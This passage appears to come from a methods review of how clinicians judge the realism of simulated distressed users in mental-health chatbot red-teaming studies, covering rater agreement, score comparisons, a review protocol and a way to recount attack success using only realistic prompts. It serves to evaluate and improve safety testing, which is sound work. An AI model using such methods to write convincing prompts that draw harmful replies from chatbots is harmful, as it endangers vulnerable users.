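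Professional training doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies. It concludes that they disagreed on principle about what makes a good reply, so better rater training would not remove the disagreement. In *SAFE-Teen*, three clinicians judging the same chatbot replies reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.55. The experts in both studies rated replies, as did EvoTox's psychologists. Agreement on whether a prompt is realistic may be higher or lower, so a study has to measure it separately.

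### 27 wins out of 28

The study by Xu and colleagues, whose method simulates a distressed client in counselling, comes closest to testing the claim about human-like prompts. Three annotators with clinical psychology backgrounds and practical counselling experience independently compared prompts from the new method with prompts from four baselines, in random order and without the methods' names. They judged which prompt sounded more like a genuinely distressed client, considering how the language flowed, its emotional tone and how the client resisted. The new method won 96.4% of 28 comparisons, and all three annotators chose the same prompt in 92.9% of them.

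These percentages match 27 and 26 out of 28. For example, 26 unanimous wins, one 2–1 win and one 2–1 loss would produce both. The new method would then also have 81 of the 84 individual votes, again 96.4%.

An exact 95% confidence interval for 27 out of 28 is about 82% to nearly 100%, so the annotators' preference is clear but its size is uncertain. The number of comparisons is also somewhat unclear. The appendix mentions 28 "between PCSA and each baseline" (PCSA is the new method), which could mean 112 in total. The percentages would fit 108 and 104 out of 112 equally well, and the interval for 108 would be about 91% to 99%. If there were only 28 comparisons, each baseline appeared in about seven, and even seven wins out of seven are compatible with a true win rate as low as 59%.

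The high unanimity adds little information beyond the win rate. If each annotator independently picked the overall favourite 96.4% of the time, regardless of the pair shown, all three would pick it in 0.964³ ≈ 90% of comparisons, or about 25 out of 28. A strong general preference could therefore explain the observed 26, so this count can't show that the annotators agreed about which individual prompts were more convincing.

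The baselines were also easy to beat on this question. In the paper's examples, one sends the target model a numbered list of instructions for rewriting a text, and another sends a single line about format. Neither is designed to sound like a client. Annotators could see differences this large even without the methods' names, and could soon have learned to recognise the new method's style. The written instructions may also have encouraged a favourable view, since they listed ensuring that the simulated clients "are clinically authentic" as one goal of the task.

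Xu and colleagues say in the main text that annotators rated each prompt on a scale, but in the appendix they say that annotators chose between prompts in pairs. A scale could have shown how realistic the prompts were, but the paper reports only wins. A prompt can win every comparison against formatting instructions and still sound unlike any real client. Xu and colleagues used no actual therapy transcripts and report no comparison with real clients' words. Their study is good evidence that the new method's prompts sound more like a client than the baselines' do, but it doesn't show how close they come to sounding like a real one.

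### Scores from larger studies

Other researchers have asked clinicians to score simulated clients directly. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated users with conditions such as depression or mania who try to draw harmful replies from a chatbot. Twenty-seven clinicians gave 488 ratings, choosing "Reads as genuine" 44% of the time, "Broadly plausible" 36% and "Clearly artificial" 1%.

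Bentley and colleagues checked VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. One clinician had helped write the simulated users' profiles, so Bentley and colleagues excluded that person's realism ratings, leaving 208 ratings. In *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026), three clinical psychologists rated 46 psychiatric interviews with a simulated patient that was not designed to provoke anything.

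| Study | What the raters read | What they rated | Mean out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Single exchanges with a chatbot | From "Clearly artificial" to "Reads as genuine" | 4.15 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Whole conversations | How realistically the user presented as someone with mental health concerns | 3.43 |
| Bentley and colleagues | The same conversations | How realistic the user's way of communicating was | 2.89 |
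| Steenstra and colleagues | Transcripts, with the patient's profile and simulated thoughts | Whether the patient felt authentic | 3.63 |
| Steenstra and colleagues | The same material | Whether the patient could be mistaken for a real one | 3.47 |
| Shin and colleagues | Whole interviews | How realistic the conversation was | 4.65 |

Realism scores depend on what raters are asked, so these scores don't establish that Shin and colleagues have the most realistic patients and Bentley and colleagues the least. In the VERA-MH study, the same clinicians scored the same conversations half a point lower on average for communication than for presentation. The median was 3 for communication and 4 for presentation, and Bentley and colleagues call a 4 "mostly realistic". Steenstra and colleagues' items ranged from 3.47 to 4.27. The highest-scoring item covered the simulated week after a session, including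 a journal entry, and has little to do with how the patient talks. Their overall score of 3.77 includes that item, but the three items closest to realism average about 3.6.

The amount of text experts read also affects their ratings. The clinicians in the VERA-MH study complained most about repetition, which is hard to notice in a single exchange. Part of the gap between 2.89 and 4.15 may therefore come from reading whole conversations instead of short pieces. Steenstra and colleagues also showed their evaluators the patient's simulated thoughts, which may have made an odd remark seem reasonable or exposed a contradiction that wasn't visible in the dialogue alone.

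Two studies with identical ratings can report different scores if they combine the ratings differently. Shin and colleagues took the majority rating for each conversation and then averaged those ratings across conversations. If three experts give 5, 5 and 2, the majority rating is 5 but the mean is 4. Studies also use different answer formats, and the results of the following two can't be converted into each other. In *DischargeBench* (2026), which simulates patients leaving hospital, physicians agreed or strongly agreed with at least 91% of the favourable statements about the patients. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), one clinician rated the simulated patients slightly realistic, four rated them moderately realistic and one rated them very realistic.

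Some of the differences between studies are probably real. A cooperative patient who answers a doctor's questions is easier to imitate than a suicidal one who hides things. The language model that plays the user also affects the results. In the VERA-MH study, the mean communication score was 2.52 with Claude Opus 4.1 and 3.21 with Gemini 3, although both used the same ten profiles. Bentley and colleagues advise caution because these groups were small.

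Agreement figures often measure something other than realism. The alpha of 0.77 in the VERA-MH study measures agreement about the safety of the chatbot's behaviour. The equivalent figure of 0.31 from Weilnhammer and colleagues measures agreement about how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was. In the study by Steenstra and colleagues, apparently only one evaluator read each transcript, so agreement cannot be calculated. The transcripts' overall score of 3.77 was significantly above 3, the neutral midpoint. But that score would be excellent if the same evaluators had given real patients' transcripts 3.8, and poor if they had given them 4.8.

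### Choosing between two simulators

Comparing two simulators is safer when the same experts answer the same question about the same cases. Mock and colleagues did this to choose the model that would play their teenagers. Four clinicians rated ten conversations without knowing which of two models had written the teenager's messages. Of the 12 ratings for GPT-5.6 Terra, seven were "very realistic" and five were "mostly realistic". Of the 12 for GPT-5.4 Mini, four were "very realistic", seven were "mostly realistic" and one was "mixed". Picking Terra was sensible, but if the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large in "very realistic" ratings would arise about 41% of the time.

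Experts can also question a simulated patient instead of reading a fixed transcript. By returning to a subject, they can catch contradictions that would never have come up in the transcript. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), two psychology experts interviewed two versions of each of 30 simulated patients without knowing which version they had. One version worked from a detailed clinical profile and the other from the raw case notes. The experts flagged at least one error in four of the 30 interviews with the first version and 16 of the 30 with the second, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The paper doesn't claim that its simulated patients are equivalent to real ones.

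Patients often describe symptoms vaguely, while simulated patients tend to give a doctor everything needed for a diagnosis. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) made an emergency medicine patient simulator vaguer about details such as where a pain is and when it began. Three board-certified physicians then compared it with the original on 41 dialogues, where the two versions differed only in the patient's last reply. They preferred the vaguer patient in 46.3% of cases and the original in 24.4%, and found the two comparable in 29.3%.

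The three experts agreed less often than chance would predict. At least two of them gave the same answer on 70% of the dialogues, but this would have happened on about 80% if they had picked answers at random in the same overall proportions.

### Real messages as a yardstick

Mixing real messages in with the generated ones would show how the same panel scores messages from real users. Such messages are hard to obtain. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) notes that privacy rules often prevent access to patients' conversations, and uses people playing patients as an imperfect substitute.

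Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) used this substitute in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*. They showed 50 psychology students ten dialogues with a patient played by GPT-4o and ten with a patient played by a doctor. The students correctly identified 42% of the generated patients and 81% of the human ones. The paper emphasises that 42% is below chance. But the students called 58% of the generated patients human, compared with 81% of the human ones, so they did perceive a difference, although they were inclined to answer "human".

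Half of the students received a short hint that computers write more formally and avoid fillers such as "um". Students without the hint called 78% of the human patients and 68% of the generated ones human. Students with the hint called 85% of the human patients and 48% of the generated ones human. The generated text contained plenty of clues, but most students without the hint didn't know what to look for.

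The raters were students, so the study can't show whether clinicians would have noticed more. The control was also imperfect, because a doctor playing a patient knows which symptoms matter and may describe them in a more orderly way than a patient would. A generated prompt that matches this control might still differ from real patients' messages.

### A protocol for expert review

1. Recruit experts who know the users in question, preferably from several employers, and exclude anyone who helped to write the prompts. All the clinicians in the VERA-MH study worked for the company that ran it. Bentley and colleagues warn that this may have raised agreement.

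2. Collect real messages from a similar service as controls, with permission and without identifying details. Match them by position in the conversation as well as by topic and length. If only role-played messages are available, name them as such in the report.

3. Mix the real messages with prompts from every method, blinded and shuffled as in any rating study, and don't reveal the proportion of real ones. Give the same kind of short description of the user with every text, such as age and situation, but leave out simulated thoughts, which real messages don't have.

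4. Ask about realism and severity separately. "How likely is it that someone in this situation would write this?" is a different question from "How serious is the risk?" A message from a person in acute danger can be entirely realistic, and a mild complaint can be obviously artificial.

5. Ask whether the text fits the user it is meant to represent. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, and nearly all the mismatches were too low. Their ratings of how openly the user spoke matched only 37% of the time, when guessing among three levels would match about a third. A study of clients who hide their intentions would need to know this even if the clients sounded natural.

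6. Have the experts record a reason for each rating before they discuss it with anyone. They should also note whether they are thinking of one person they have worked with, a common pattern or a guess. Mock and colleagues had their clinicians state something similar for every scenario they wrote. "Repeats himself" and "no teenager would admit this so soon" require different repairs.

7. Report agreement on realism itself, along with the full spread of answers. Put the real messages' scores beside those of each method.

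8. Decide beforehand which rating counts as realistic. Then remove the unrealistic prompts from every method, including the baselines, and recalculate success.

### Recalculating success

The last step links the claim that a method is strong with the claim that its prompts look human. A method can have a high success rate and mostly realistic prompts while its successes come from the unrealistic ones. Suppose two methods each write one prompt for each of 100 goals:

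| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Goals achieved | 60 | 45 |
| Prompts judged realistic | 50 | 90 |
| Goals achieved with a realistic prompt | 24 | 36 |
| Success with realistic prompts, as a share of all goals | 24% | 36% |
| Success as a share of realistic prompts only | 48% | 40% |

Method A leads by 60% to 45% before the review. If only successes with realistic prompts count, B leads by 36% to 24%. Dividing by the number of realistic prompts puts A ahead again, but it drops half of A's goals and only a tenth of B's, and A's remaining goals may be the easy ones. The share of all goals that succeed with a realistic prompt is a safer comparison because both methods are tested on the same 100 goals. It also takes less work to measure, since the experts only have to read the prompts that succeeded.

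When a method makes several attempts at a goal, the goal should count as achieved if at least one successful prompt is realistic. The experts therefore need to see all the successful prompts for a goal, or enough of them to find a realistic one. As with a second judge, this works only if every method keeps running after its first success.

The share of real messages that the experts reject shows how strict they are. If they reject 15% of real messages as unrealistic, a method with perfectly realistic prompts would lose about 15% of its successes in a test with one prompt per goal. Repeating the calculation with a stricter and a looser cut-off shows whether the ranking depends on the cut-off. In a related check, Bentley and colleagues compared their automated judge with the clinicians at different levels of realism and found that agreement looked similar throughout.

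A baseline that loses most of its successes in this way may not have been designed to produce prompts that sound like a user's. As with the fluency limit, researchers should adapt the baseline before the final comparison, for example by giving its generator the same user descriptions as the new method.
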